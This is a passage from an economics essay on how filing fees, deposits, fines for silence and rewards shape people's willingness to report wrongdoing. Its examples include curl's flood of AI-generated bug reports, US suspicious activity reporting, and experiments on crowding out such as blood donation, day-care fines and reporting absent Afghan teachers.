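An authority that doesn't want to take everyone to court can ask for money with the report. It keeps a *filing fee* whether the report is right or wrong, so the fee adds to the reporter's cost C. It returns a *deposit* if the report proves right, so the deposit acts as the penalty F. With a deposit, unlike a fine, the authority already has the money and doesn't need to collect it from someone who may be unable to pay.

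If an AI system drafts the temp's report and the cost falls from $1,000 to $50, a $10,000 reward puts the break-even confidence at 0.5%, as it did with the online form. A fee of $950 brings it back to 10%. The deposit D that does the same follows from the break-even formula:

D = (p\*R − C) / (1 − p\*) = (1,000 − 50) / 0.9 ≈ $1,056

Cutting the reward to $500 would also give 10%, but the three schemes treat people with strong evidence very differently.

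| Scheme | Gain at 5% | Gain at 10% | Gain at 50% | Gain at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $450 | $950 | $4,950 | $8,950 |
| Fee of $950 | −$500 | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Deposit of $1,056 | −$553 | $0 | $4,422 | $8,844 |
| Reward cut to $500 | −$25 | $0 | $200 | $400 |

The deposit costs a confident reporter almost nothing but is expensive for anyone who reports in bulk. A person who sends 1,000 reports, each with a 1% chance of being right, spends $50,000 and earns $100,000 on average without the deposit, but loses about $995,000 with it.

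The temp's threshold depends on when the authority returns the deposit. Suppose the authority confirms only 30% of correct reports, because it lacks the staff or the evidence. If it returns deposits only for confirmed reports, the threshold rises to 33%, the same as with the fee. If it keeps the deposit only when it finds a report to be false, the threshold is 27%. The second rule is better for honest people, but if the authority received more bad reports than it had time to check, it would have to return the deposits on the unchecked ones.

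Casey and Niblett considered requiring a deposit with tips to the SEC. Because the SEC decides whether and how hard to investigate, it could ignore a good tip and keep the money. A court would have to review its decisions, and they think the result would resemble a clumsier version of the False Claims Act. An independent body could hold the deposits or give forfeited ones to charity. This would remove the SEC's financial incentive to ignore good tips, but not the suspicion that it had investigated carelessly.

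Fees and deposits also exclude people who can't afford them, possibly including the temp. Paying can also identify an anonymous reporter, unless a lawyer pays on their behalf. A $50 deposit would avoid most of these problems, but it would raise the temp's confidence threshold only from 0.5% to 1%.

### When a report takes a minute to write

*Bug bounties*, which are rewards for reporting software flaws, were an early test of letting people send reports for free. In 2014 Casey and Niblett predicted that Facebook, which paid at least $500 per bug, would receive too many reports because sending one cost nothing. They mention a man who reported a real flaw that let him post on strangers' private pages. Facebook ignored him, so he used the flaw to complain on the page of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and he didn't get the reward.

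AI made such reports much easier to write. The clearest record comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. People reported security flaws to curl through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many organisations. In September 2025 curl was getting three or four reports a week. Assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually occupied several of the team's seven members (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

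By early 2026, Stenberg put the share of reports containing false AI-generated claims at 30% to 70%. Some described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to a LINUX.ORG.RU news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). A 4% chance of a $1,000 bounty is worth $40 on average, which is too little for a day of reading code but enough to make it worthwhile to ask a chatbot for a report.

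LWN, a news site about free software, reported that Stenberg tried several remedies before he gave up on the bounty. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, though not enough. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

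Bans failed because creating a new identity was free. A deposit would avoid this problem, since each new account would have to pay again. Penalties for fabrication would have done little, because Stenberg says that many of these reporters believed they had found something and couldn't tell the AI's inventions from the truth. Someone who is wrongly 90% sure will pay a deposit too, but after losing $1,056 they might be more careful the next time, or at least run the code. However, Stenberg wanted anyone to be able to report a problem, and a volunteer who notices a flaw in free software is unlikely to pay to report it.

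In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg says that invented reports have been practically gone since spring. It isn't clear how much of this was due to ending the bounty, because AI systems also became much better at finding real flaws during that time. Curl still received hundreds of reports within a few months, although nobody was paying for them. All were written with some help from AI, and most were accurate. When a report takes only a prompt or two, credit for finding a flaw or plain curiosity may be enough to motivate people.

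Accurate reports can be harder to deal with than false ones. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg notes that better reports take longer to assess, and that several people running the same tools send duplicates. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. From 26 October it required people to post minor flaws publicly, where outsiders could help, and reserved private reports for serious ones. Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that over 90% of submissions in recent years had been for less than serious flaws. The team couldn't ignore the minor ones, because somebody else would then register them as official vulnerabilities.

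Ten days later, curl received a single automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities. It came from the AI company Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the service itself rated 44 of the vulnerabilities low in severity and one medium.

A deposit wouldn't help with an email like this if its claims were true, because the sender would get all the money back. Filtering on confidence doesn't help when reports are accurate but unimportant. If dealing with a flaw costs $800 of someone's time and fixing it is worth $500, the report isn't worth having even if it is certainly correct. A non-refundable fee of $300 or more, or a reward that starts only at a certain severity, would work better. It would also help if reporters supplied working fixes, though Stenberg says few do.

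Securities regulators may be the next to receive large numbers of weak reports. In *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) warned that AI would let people search large collections of documents for possible violations and file tips in bulk. They noted that filing a frivolous tip is free, while the SEC has to spend resources on it, and that a tip can rest entirely on public data. A firm could use AI to file weak claims against all of its competitors.

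The SEC's numbers are consistent with this warning but don't confirm it, because the published totals don't show how many tipsters used AI. Two people sent more than half of the tips in fiscal 2024. Excluding theirs, the SEC received fewer than 11,000 tips that year and about 15,000 in 2025. Those two people show that a free channel can fill up without much technology. A deposit of even $50 per tip would have cost them more than $700,000 in 2024 if all their tips had failed.

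Schneier and Sanders also suggest that a company could send the SEC a stream of true but minor tips about other firms, or even about itself, to keep investigators away from its own larger fraud. A deposit wouldn't stop this, because 1,000 tips at $1,056 each would tie up about $1 million, which the SEC would have to return.

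## Penalties for staying silent

Banks and other financial firms sent 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2025 to FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects them, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is nearly 180 times the number of tips the SEC received that year. Nobody pays the firms for these reports, and they file them because the government can fine them if they don't.

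Let L be the *penalty for silence*, which a person loses for not reporting something that turns out to be true. Silence is then worth −pL instead of 0. Setting this equal to the value of reporting, pR − (1 − p)F − C, gives

p* = (C + F) / (R + F + L)

Adding a dollar to L lowers the threshold as much as adding a dollar to the reward. For the wheelchair clerk, who would lose $10,000 by reporting, either a $100,000 reward or a $100,000 fine for silence gives a threshold of 10%, and using both gives 5%. The finance director, who would lose $150,000 by reporting, would not report for a $100,000 reward alone, but would report at 75% confidence or higher if there were also a $100,000 fine for silence.

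For the clerk, though, a fine is much worse than a reward. A clerk who is 10% sure is no worse off with the reward than one who never saw the invoices, but with the fine loses $10,000 on average whether they report or not. If the law punishes only people who noticed something, the clerk is safest not looking closely at the invoices.

With no reward for reporting and no penalty for being wrong, the confidence threshold for reporting is C/L, where C is the cost of reporting and L is the fine for staying silent. A farmer deciding whether to protect a crop uses the same rule. If the fine is 1,000 times the cost of reporting, the threshold is 0.1%, and on average 999 out of 1,000 reports at that confidence will be wrong. The reporter doesn't pay for the investigations or bear the harm to innocent people, so neither discourages weak reports.

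All this assumes that the authority finds out who kept silent. If it catches only one in twenty of them, a $100,000 fine costs the clerk $5,000 on average when the suspicion is true, and the clerk stays silent even when certain. The fine would have to be $2 million to restore the 10% threshold. Few clerks could pay a fine that large, though a bank could.

### What the bank sees and what the government sees

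US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Money launderers, who disguise criminal money as legitimate, avoid these reports by splitting their deposits into smaller ones. So in 1996 the United States added the *suspicious activity report*, which a bank files on anything it considers suspicious. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers can't learn what triggers a report. AmSouth Bank had to pay $50 million for failing to file, but nobody fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer, so banks have a reason to report even unlikely suspects. One bank reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

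Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built the first formal model of a bank that must report suspected money laundering or risk a fine. The bank decides whether to pay for checking a transfer. If it does, it sees an imperfect sign of whether the transfer is laundering and decides whether to report it. In the model, the government learns only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form doesn't convey everything a compliance officer knows about a customer. The government then chooses how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

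Suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering. Checking a transfer costs the bank $10 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and filing a report costs $300. The check flags 90 launderers and 990 honest customers, so the chance of laundering is one in twelve for a flagged transfer and about one in 890 for an unflagged one.

The government investigates harder where laundering is likelier. Say its chance of learning the truth about a transfer is six times the probability of laundering, which makes it 50% for flagged transfers and 0.7% for unflagged ones, if the reports tell it which is which. If they don't, every transfer looks the same and the chance is 6% for all of them. What the reports reveal depends on the fine:

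| Penalty for silence | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are right | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Checks nothing, reports nothing | 0 | – | 6 |
| $10 million | Reports flagged transfers | 1,080 | 8.3% | 45 |
| $100 million | Reports every transfer | 10,000 | 1% | 6 |

The middle result holds for fines between about $700,000 and $40 million. Below that range, checking isn't worthwhile for the bank. The upper limit comes from the C/L rule, taking into account the chance of getting caught. If the bank doesn't report an unflagged transfer, the chance that the transfer is laundering and the government finds out is about one in 133,000, so a $300 report is worth filing once the fine exceeds about $40 million.

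Ten thousand reports then contain less information than 1,080. In both cases the government learns the truth about 600 transfers on average, but it finds 45 launderers when the bank is selective and six when the bank reports everything. Selective reporting costs the government more, though, because in the model the cost of an investigation rises with the square of its effort. A $100 million fine is also worse than no fine. The government finds six launderers either way, but with the fine the bank spends $3.1 million on checks and reports that provide no information. Takáts concludes that a government unsure of the right fine should prefer a lower one.

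He also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because greater harm makes the government investigate harder, which raises the bank's chance of being fined. If the harm in this example rose by half, the upper limit would drop from $40 million to about $26.5 million, and a $30 million fine that previously worked would lead to indiscriminate reporting. By this argument, the higher fines that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have been a mistake.

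Real banks see more than two kinds of transfer, so their reports would probably get worse gradually as fines rise, rather than suddenly at $40 million.

### Lower fines or dearer reports

Lower fines are one remedy. Takáts also suggests a "safe harbor", a period in which the government promises not to fine banks with a good reporting record.

He makes a stronger case for charging banks a fee for each report. Suppose software cuts the cost of filing from $300 to $1 while a check still costs $10. No fine then works, because any fine large enough to make the bank check its customers also makes it report all of them. Charging $299 a report restores the old range of workable fines. The fee works much like the one that kept the temp's threshold at 10%, except that it offsets a fine instead of a reward. It also makes the bank take into account a harm it otherwise ignores, since each weak report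 makes all the others less informative. The government could return the money to the industry without weakening the incentive, as long as a bank's share didn't depend on how many reports it had filed.

No country in these studies seems to have charged people for reporting crime, and a minister would understandably be reluctant to announce such a charge.

### More reports, but better or worse?

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States between 1996 and 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed flat. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct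 or transaction identified is suspicious".

This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because prosecutors had other priorities after 2001 and the figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence.

European studies give a more mixed picture. Between 2007 and 2010, the United States and European countries replaced fixed reporting criteria with a "risk-based" approach, in which banks use their own judgement. The change was partly meant to reduce useless reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, describe Unger and van Waarden's comparison of how this change went in the United States and the Netherlands. They also study the effect of Italian supervisors' bank inspections in 2012 and 2013 by comparing inspected banks with uninspected ones. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio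 and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, study Italian reports from 2009 to 2012.

| Study | What changed | Number of reports | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takáts, United States | Higher fines | Rose steeply | Prosecutions fell |
| Unger and van Waarden, United States | Risk-based approach | Rose | No improvement |
| Unger and van Waarden, Netherlands | Risk-based approach | Over-reporting fell | Improved |
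| dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, Italy | Risk-based approach | – | More false reports, fewer missed cases |
| Gara and colleagues, Italy | Inspections | Rose | High-risk reports rose too |

The inspection study has the best design, because it compares banks under the same law at the same time. The increase came mostly from inspections that ended in some action against the bank, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. The researchers work for the Bank of Italy, which carries out many of these inspections, but they had detailed data on each report's quality that outsiders lack.

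Their result is more compatible with Takáts's model than it may seem. In his model, more pressure improves reports until the fine passes the upper limit, so Italian banks may have been under too little pressure. An inspector can also show a bank which transfers it should have reported, which a fine alone can't do.

The finding of more false reports in Italy is weaker because dalla Pellegrina and colleagues inferred the errors from a model of how banks decide instead of counting them. It is also compatible with the inspection study, since banks that lower their threshold for reporting send more true reports and more false ones. Whether that counts as "crying wolf" depends on how much the extra true reports help and how much the extra false ones harm.

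The Dutch result suggests that how supervisors behave matters as much as the rules. Gara and colleagues report that Dutch supervisors relied on teaching banks what to look for, while American supervisors preferred harsh sanctions. The comparison covers only two countries, so many other differences could explain the gap.

### Defensive filing today

US filings rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), ten institutions sent about 45% of that year's filings. That works out to an average of nearly 600 a day each. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties across three cases.

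It is hard to tell how many of these reports are useful. The FBI counted about 20,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 that named subjects of its investigations in five major programmes, or 0.4% of the year's total. This count excludes use by hundreds of other agencies with access to the data, and reports that may matter later.

Of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% involved a main subject who already appeared in some filing by a bank or other business, including routine cash reports. But only about one case in ten began with a suspicious activity report. The Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the reporting law, notes that the share that began with any filing has fallen four years in a row.

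In Takáts's model, investigators use reports to decide where to start, and weak reports make the good ones harder to find. But an investigator who already has a suspect can search the database by name, however many other people are in it. So a flood of reports may have made them useless for finding new suspects but still useful for looking up known ones. The flood also leaves a great many innocent people on file.

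Regulators have begun to reduce the pressure on banks to report. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators said that a bank needn't report a transaction merely because it is close to $10,000 (Orrick, *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements*, 2025). RegAlert's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) adds that banks needn't document a decision not to report.

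Documentation costs could have a large effect on the threshold for reporting. If a report costs $300 and a note explaining why there is no report costs $250, reporting costs only $50 more than silence. Without the note, the difference is $300, so the threshold rises sixfold, for example from 0.1% to 0.6%, even if the fines stay the same. The guidance didn't change the law, though, and a bank that fears its examiner may keep writing the notes.

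In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform, accepting that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes. Supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, and the Federal Reserve proposed the same in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these as proposals in late October. The reform would leave the reporting requirements unchanged but make a fine for a single missed report less likely, which would raise the confidence threshold for reporting just as a smaller fine would. Banks may not expect fewer fines until they see them, because in August FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS's brokerage arm, FinCEN's largest ever on a broker-dealer.

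### Fines, rewards and orders in the laboratory

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, compared fines for silence with rewards and plain orders to report. They put 505 participants in Germany into groups of five, and each person started with 100 points worth 5 euro cents apiece. One member could switch to a split that gave themselves and a second member 120 points each, cut a third to 60, and left the other two at 100. One of the two left at 100 was the authority, who didn't know about the switch. Any member except the wrongdoer could report it to the authority at a cost of six points, and the authority could then deduct points from the wrongdoer.

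Some groups had no incentive to report. Others were offered a reward of 10 or 50 points, faced a fine of 10 or 50 points for silence, or read a sentence in the instructions obliging them to report. The table gives the share willing to report the switch.

| Incentive | Everyone | Gained from the switch | Unaffected | Lost from the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Order to report | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
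| Reward of 10 | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

A reward of 10 points and a fine of 10 points both make reporting worth four points more than silence, but the fine increased reporting more, mainly among people who had profited from the misconduct. Schmolke and Utikal suggest that people dislike losing points more than they like gaining them. Each subgroup figure is based on only 15 to 18 people, so the details are rough. The order to report cost nothing and raised reporting by 22 percentage points, which is encouraging for employers who can't afford rewards.

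The size of the fine made no significant difference, but everyone in this experiment knew for certain what had happened. For someone who is sure, a fine of 10 already exceeds the cost of six for reporting. An unsure person would need to be 60% confident to report with a fine of 10, and 12% confident with a fine of 50. Because nobody was unsure, the experiment couldn't produce the useless reports that Takáts worried about. Nobody could send a false report either, because a report always revealed the wrongdoer's true choice.

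The experimenters also caught everyone who stayed silent. Schmolke and Utikal note that an authority usually wants informants because it can't see what is happening, so it will seldom discover who knew and kept quiet. They think rewards work better in that situation, since people who know something come forward to collect. A bank keeps records of every transfer, so an inspector can ask years later why nobody reported one, but there is no such record of the clerk's doubts about Sunday deliveries.

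## How payment can weaken other reasons to report

A reward brings people forward only if it adds to the reasons they already had. Many people report wrongdoing because they want it to stop, and being paid might weaken that motive. Economists call this *crowding out*.

This *non-monetary motive* is V, the value that the reporter places on exposing a real wrong. It adds to the reward R, so the break-even confidence is

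p* = (C + F) / (R + V + F)

Suppose reporting still costs the temp at the wheelchair firm $1,000, being wrong carries no penalty, and the temp values exposing a real fraud at $4,000. Without a reward, the temp reports if at least 25% confident that the fraud is real. Now suppose that offering any reward, however small, cuts that $4,000 value, V, to $1,000.

| Reward | Threshold if V stays at $4,000 | Threshold if V falls to $1,000 |
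|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | 50% |
| $3,000 | 14% | 25% |
| $6,000 | 10% | 14% |
| $9,000 | 8% | 10% |

A $1,000 reward doubles the temp's threshold, and a $3,000 reward returns it to its original level. A reward lowers the threshold only if it exceeds the value of the motive it removes, which is $3,000 here. This is true with or without a penalty for wrong reports, because the formula always adds R and V.

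Uncertain payment makes the problem worse, because the offer weakens the motive immediately but the money may never come. If the authority acts on every correct report but pays for only 30% of them, a $3,000 reward raises the temp's threshold to 53%. A $10,000 reward brings the threshold back to 25%, and a $30,000 reward lowers it to 10%.

The offer also changes who reports. A colleague who has the same $1,000 cost but doesn't care about the fraud never reports without a reward. With a $1,000 reward, this colleague reports only when certain, so the authority loses some of the temp's reports and gains almost none from the colleague. With a $3,000 reward, the temp reports at 25% confidence and the colleague at 33%. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023) describes an experiment on a related prediction, that crowding out is more likely among people who were already highly motivated.

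### Why a payment might reduce the motive

One explanation is that payment leads people to treat a moral question as a financial one. Someone who finds false invoices may ask whether it would be right to keep quiet. With $1,000 on offer, they may ask instead whether the money is worth an afternoon with a lawyer. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, argue that people respond differently when money is mentioned. On this view, offering any reward lowers V, but increasing the reward then makes people more likely to report, as usual.

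Psychologists had already found a similar effect. Gneezy and Rustichini recount that in 1971 Edward Deci paid one group of students for each puzzle they solved, and that these students later spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students he hadn't paid. In later experiments, the effect appeared only when people expected the payment and it depended on their performance. If that carries over to reporting, an authority could cover reporters' legal bills without weakening their other reasons to report, as long as it paid whether or not the report proved right. It could also give unexpected awards, but only until people came to expect them.

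Another explanation is reputation. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who act partly on principle, partly for money and partly to look good. Others see what a person does but not why, so an unpaid report is good evidence of principle, while someone who reports for a reward may just have wanted the money.

In their model, observers give principle a certain weight when they explain why one person contributes more than another. If principle and liking for money are unrelated, that weight is

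1 / (1 + y²s²)

where y is the reward and s is how much people vary in their liking for money, relative to how much they vary in principle. With no reward, the weight is 1. When ys is 1, money explains as much of the difference between people as principle does, and the weight is a half. At twice that reward it is a fifth. People who wanted others to think well of them then have less reason to act, and over some range of rewards the loss can outweigh the money. Contributions fall as the reward rises through that range and increase again beyond it.

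A reward clearly makes people who report look greedier, but its effect on their reputation for principle isn't always negative, because staying silent may also look worse once more people report. The same mathematics applies to self-image if people later forget their exact motives and judge themselves by what they did, so a reward could have these effects even if nobody else knew about the report.

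People may also take a large payment as a bad sign, reasoning that nobody offers a lot of money for something easy. In Bénabou and Tirole's earlier model, from 2003, a strong incentive can reveal that a task is unpleasant or that the person offering the incentive doubts the recipient's ability. In related models, it reveals distrust. Suppose a $6,000 reward convinces the temp that reporting must cost $2,000 rather than $1,000. Even if V stays at $4,000, the threshold is then 20% instead of 10%.

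Bénabou and Tirole think this explanation suits the management of employees or children better than blood donation, where the organiser has no special knowledge. Reporting seems closer to management, because an agency that has dealt with hundreds of reporters knows how employers treat them and the temp doesn't.

Finally, it may feel wrong to harm a colleague for money. The temp might be happy to stop a fraud but ashamed to profit from getting the salesman sacked. If the shame comes from making the accusation for money, the temp feels it whether or not the report is right, so it raises C instead of lowering V. This is more expensive for the authority, because at a 10% threshold each dollar added to C requires ten more dollars of reward, while each dollar lost from V requires only one. If a reward leaves V at $4,000 but adds $1,000 of shame to C, the authority has to offer $16,000 to reach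 that threshold. It needed only $9,000 when the reward reduced V by $3,000.

### Blood donors

The modern debate began with Richard Titmuss's *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared blood donation in the United States, where most donors were paid, with Britain, where they were unpaid. Titmuss argued that paid blood would be of lower quality and cost more per usable unit, and that payment would take away people's freedom to give. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) points out that he did not predict that payment would reduce the supply of blood, though people often credit him with this. He worried about quality because paid donors have a reason to hide an illness. A paid reporter similarly has a reason to leave out facts that weaken the accusation.

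In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson tested whether payment reduces the supply of blood donors. They randomly assigned 262 students in Gothenburg who had not recently given blood to one of three offers for taking the health examination required of Swedish donors: no payment, 50 kronor (about $7), or a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

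| Share who agreed | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |

The differences across all students could easily be due to chance, but the fall among women was statistically significant. About a third of the men agreed whatever they were offered. Bénabou and Tirole think this fits their model strikingly well if women care more than men about appearing compassionate. But Mellström and Johannesson hadn't planned to compare men and women, and Niza and colleagues note that larger studies didn't find the same difference.

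Niza and colleagues reviewed seven randomised studies of incentives to give blood, with 93,328 participants, and could combine the results of five. An incentive multiplied the odds of giving blood by 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63. If 40% of people would give without an incentive, about 45% would give with one, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 52%. So there is no good evidence that payment reduces the supply of blood, and only weak evidence that it increases it. The incentives were worth between $3 and $15, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a $100,000 reward.

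### Nuclear waste

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository there. About half were willing. When the interviewers added that the government would compensate residents, the share fell to about a quarter. Offering more money made no significant difference. The proposal was real, but this was a survey and no one was paid.

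Later research on unpopular building projects gives mixed results. A large randomised experiment in Germany, *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?*, found that offering people personal compensation made them less willing to accept a new line, while compensating the community made no difference. The researchers suggest that the money may have crowded out people's willingness to support the project or alerted them to possible harm. Contrary to what the Swiss survey would suggest, a randomised choice experiment on nuclear waste, *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022), found that economic incentives reduced free-riding, where people want nuclear power but not the waste.

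In a more recent Swiss survey, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% agreed that the region hosting the repository should receive a reward as long as it wasn't excessive. But people can think a region deserves compensation without accepting a repository because of it.

### Small payments

For *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students in Haifa a 50-question test similar to an IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels for turning up, and some also earned money for each correct answer. A tenth of a shekel was worth about 3 US cents.

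| Payment per correct answer | Average correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

They also studied pairs of high-school students who collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs promised 1% of what they raised and 219 for pairs promised 10%.

The evidence for the drop at small payments is weaker than the size of the gaps suggests. If tiny payments made no difference, gaps this large would still occur about 9% of the time in the test and 10% of the time in the charity collection. Much of the gap in the test came from students who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the tiny payment scored below 16, as did six of the 40 without payment. The remaining students averaged 30.7 with the tiny payment and 33.1 without payment, a difference that wasn't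 statistically significant.

People who design rewards can misjudge their effect. Gneezy and Rustichini asked another 53 students to act as employers, who would earn a shekel for each question a test-taker got right. The employers could offer the test-taker a tenth of that shekel as an incentive, and 46 of them did, giving up money for what was probably a worse result.

It is also unclear whether larger payments undo the damage. They did in the test, but not in the Swiss survey. In the blood donation review, the estimated effect was larger for a $15 incentive than for a $5 one, but neither effect was statistically significant.

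### Late parents

In the best-known study, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six centres fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
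|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

People often conclude that the fine turned a duty into a service that parents could buy. This is possible, since a babysitter would have cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini instead emphasise that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't specify what would happen if parents were late too often, and they might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still had that information after the fine ended.

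A fine for staying silent could backfire in the same way. Suppose an employee with no moral motive would lose $1,000 by reporting and vaguely fears losing $10,000 for keeping quiet about a real fraud. This employee will report if at least 10% confident that the fraud is real. If the company then announces a $2,000 fine for silence, and the employee concludes that this is the worst that can happen, the required confidence rises to 50%.

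Fines for late parents don't always backfire. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced them at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013, and Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. They give several reasons why the result differed from Haifa's. The town consulted parents beforehand and talked about the trouble lateness caused staff, not about its cost. The fine rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst outcome. The study compares one year with the next without a control group, so something else may have reduced lateness. But it suggests that the effect of a penalty, and perhaps of a reward, depends on how the authority introduces it.

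### Telling the explanations apart

These studies can't show how payment affects reporting, because giving blood and collecting a child late don't involve accusing anyone. But the explanations make different predictions about paid reporting that researchers could test. The table assumes a reward so small that it reduces the number of reports, and shows what each explanation predicts if the authority then makes a change.

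| Why reports fell | Reports become anonymous | Reporters can give the reward to charity | The authority withdraws the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People started calculating | No recovery | Little recovery | Slow recovery, if any |
| Reporters looked greedy | Partial recovery | Recovery | Recovery |
| The reward was bad news | Recovery only if people feared retaliation | No recovery | Little recovery |
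| Harming a colleague for money felt wrong | No recovery | Recovery | Recovery |

If people take a larger reward as a sign that reporting is riskier, those offered more should expect worse retaliation, and researchers could ask them whether they do. The size of the reward should affect these expectations less among employees who have seen what happened to earlier reporters. If people are reluctant to harm a colleague for money, a reward should work better when the report leads to a fine for the company than when it leads to a particular person losing their job.

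Tests should also include people who are unsure. If a $1,000 reward cuts V to $1,000, the temp stops reporting suspicions held with 25% to 50% confidence but still reports when certain, because that report is worth $1,000 after costs. An experiment in which everyone knows the truth could therefore find no fall in reporting even though the reward had destroyed most of the temp's original motive.

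## Experiments on paying people to report

*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) tested how payment affects reporting when a report can get a colleague fired. The experiment involved 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education, most of them teachers, at 151 schools. Auditors who arrived unannounced at about 400 schools in the region found 28% of employees absent.

In the summer of 2018, surveyors phoned each employee, promised confidentiality and read out the names of ten colleagues. For each name, they asked whether that person had been at work every day of the previous week. They didn't mention that seven of the ten had been absent when the auditors came in May.

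Fiorin offered some employees 100 afghanis (about $1.30, or two hours' pay) for each colleague they reported absent, and offered the others nothing. Separately, he told some that the names would go only into an academic study, and told the rest that the names might also reach the ministry, which could cut an absentee's pay or dismiss them. No names went to the ministry, and the surveyors said so at the end of every call.

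| Employees who reported at least one absent colleague | No reward | 100 afghanis per name |
|---|---|---|
| Names go only to researchers | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Names might go to the ministry | 15.2% | 10.5% |

Without a reward, employees reported more than twice as often when the ministry might act, so many of them seem to have wanted something done about absence. The reward nearly doubled reporting when a report was harmless and cut it by about a third when a report could hurt someone. Both effects are statistically significant. For every 1,000 employees phoned, a ministry that might punish absentees would have received about 270 names without paying, or about 140 names for $180.

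Fiorin's explanation is that people dislike taking money for harming a colleague. In later interviews at the schools, 58% of those who gave an opinion thought unpaid reporting was right, but 69% had reservations about paid reporting. The reward reduced reporting only in schools where most employees opposed paying for reports. It doesn't seem to have made reporting look more dangerous, because employees expected about as much trouble with the reward as without it. Three quarters thought they might face problems for reporting, and they reported less often than the rest. Fiorin concedes that the money may instead have weakened people's sense of civic duty, which would produce the same pattern.

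### What the reward did to accuracy

Fiorin paid for every name, whether or not the colleague had been absent. In the break-even formula, such a payment lowers the cost of reporting, C, instead of adding to the reward, R, so even someone with no suspicion could profit by reporting. An employee who named all ten colleagues would have earned about an eighth of an average month's salary.

Few people exploited this. Employees were about three times as likely to report colleagues whom auditors had found absent as those found present. Neither the reward nor the possibility of punishment significantly changed the accuracy of the reports. But the comparison used only a few hundred reported names, so it could have missed a modest drop in accuracy. Fiorin also had no reliable record of who was at work that week.

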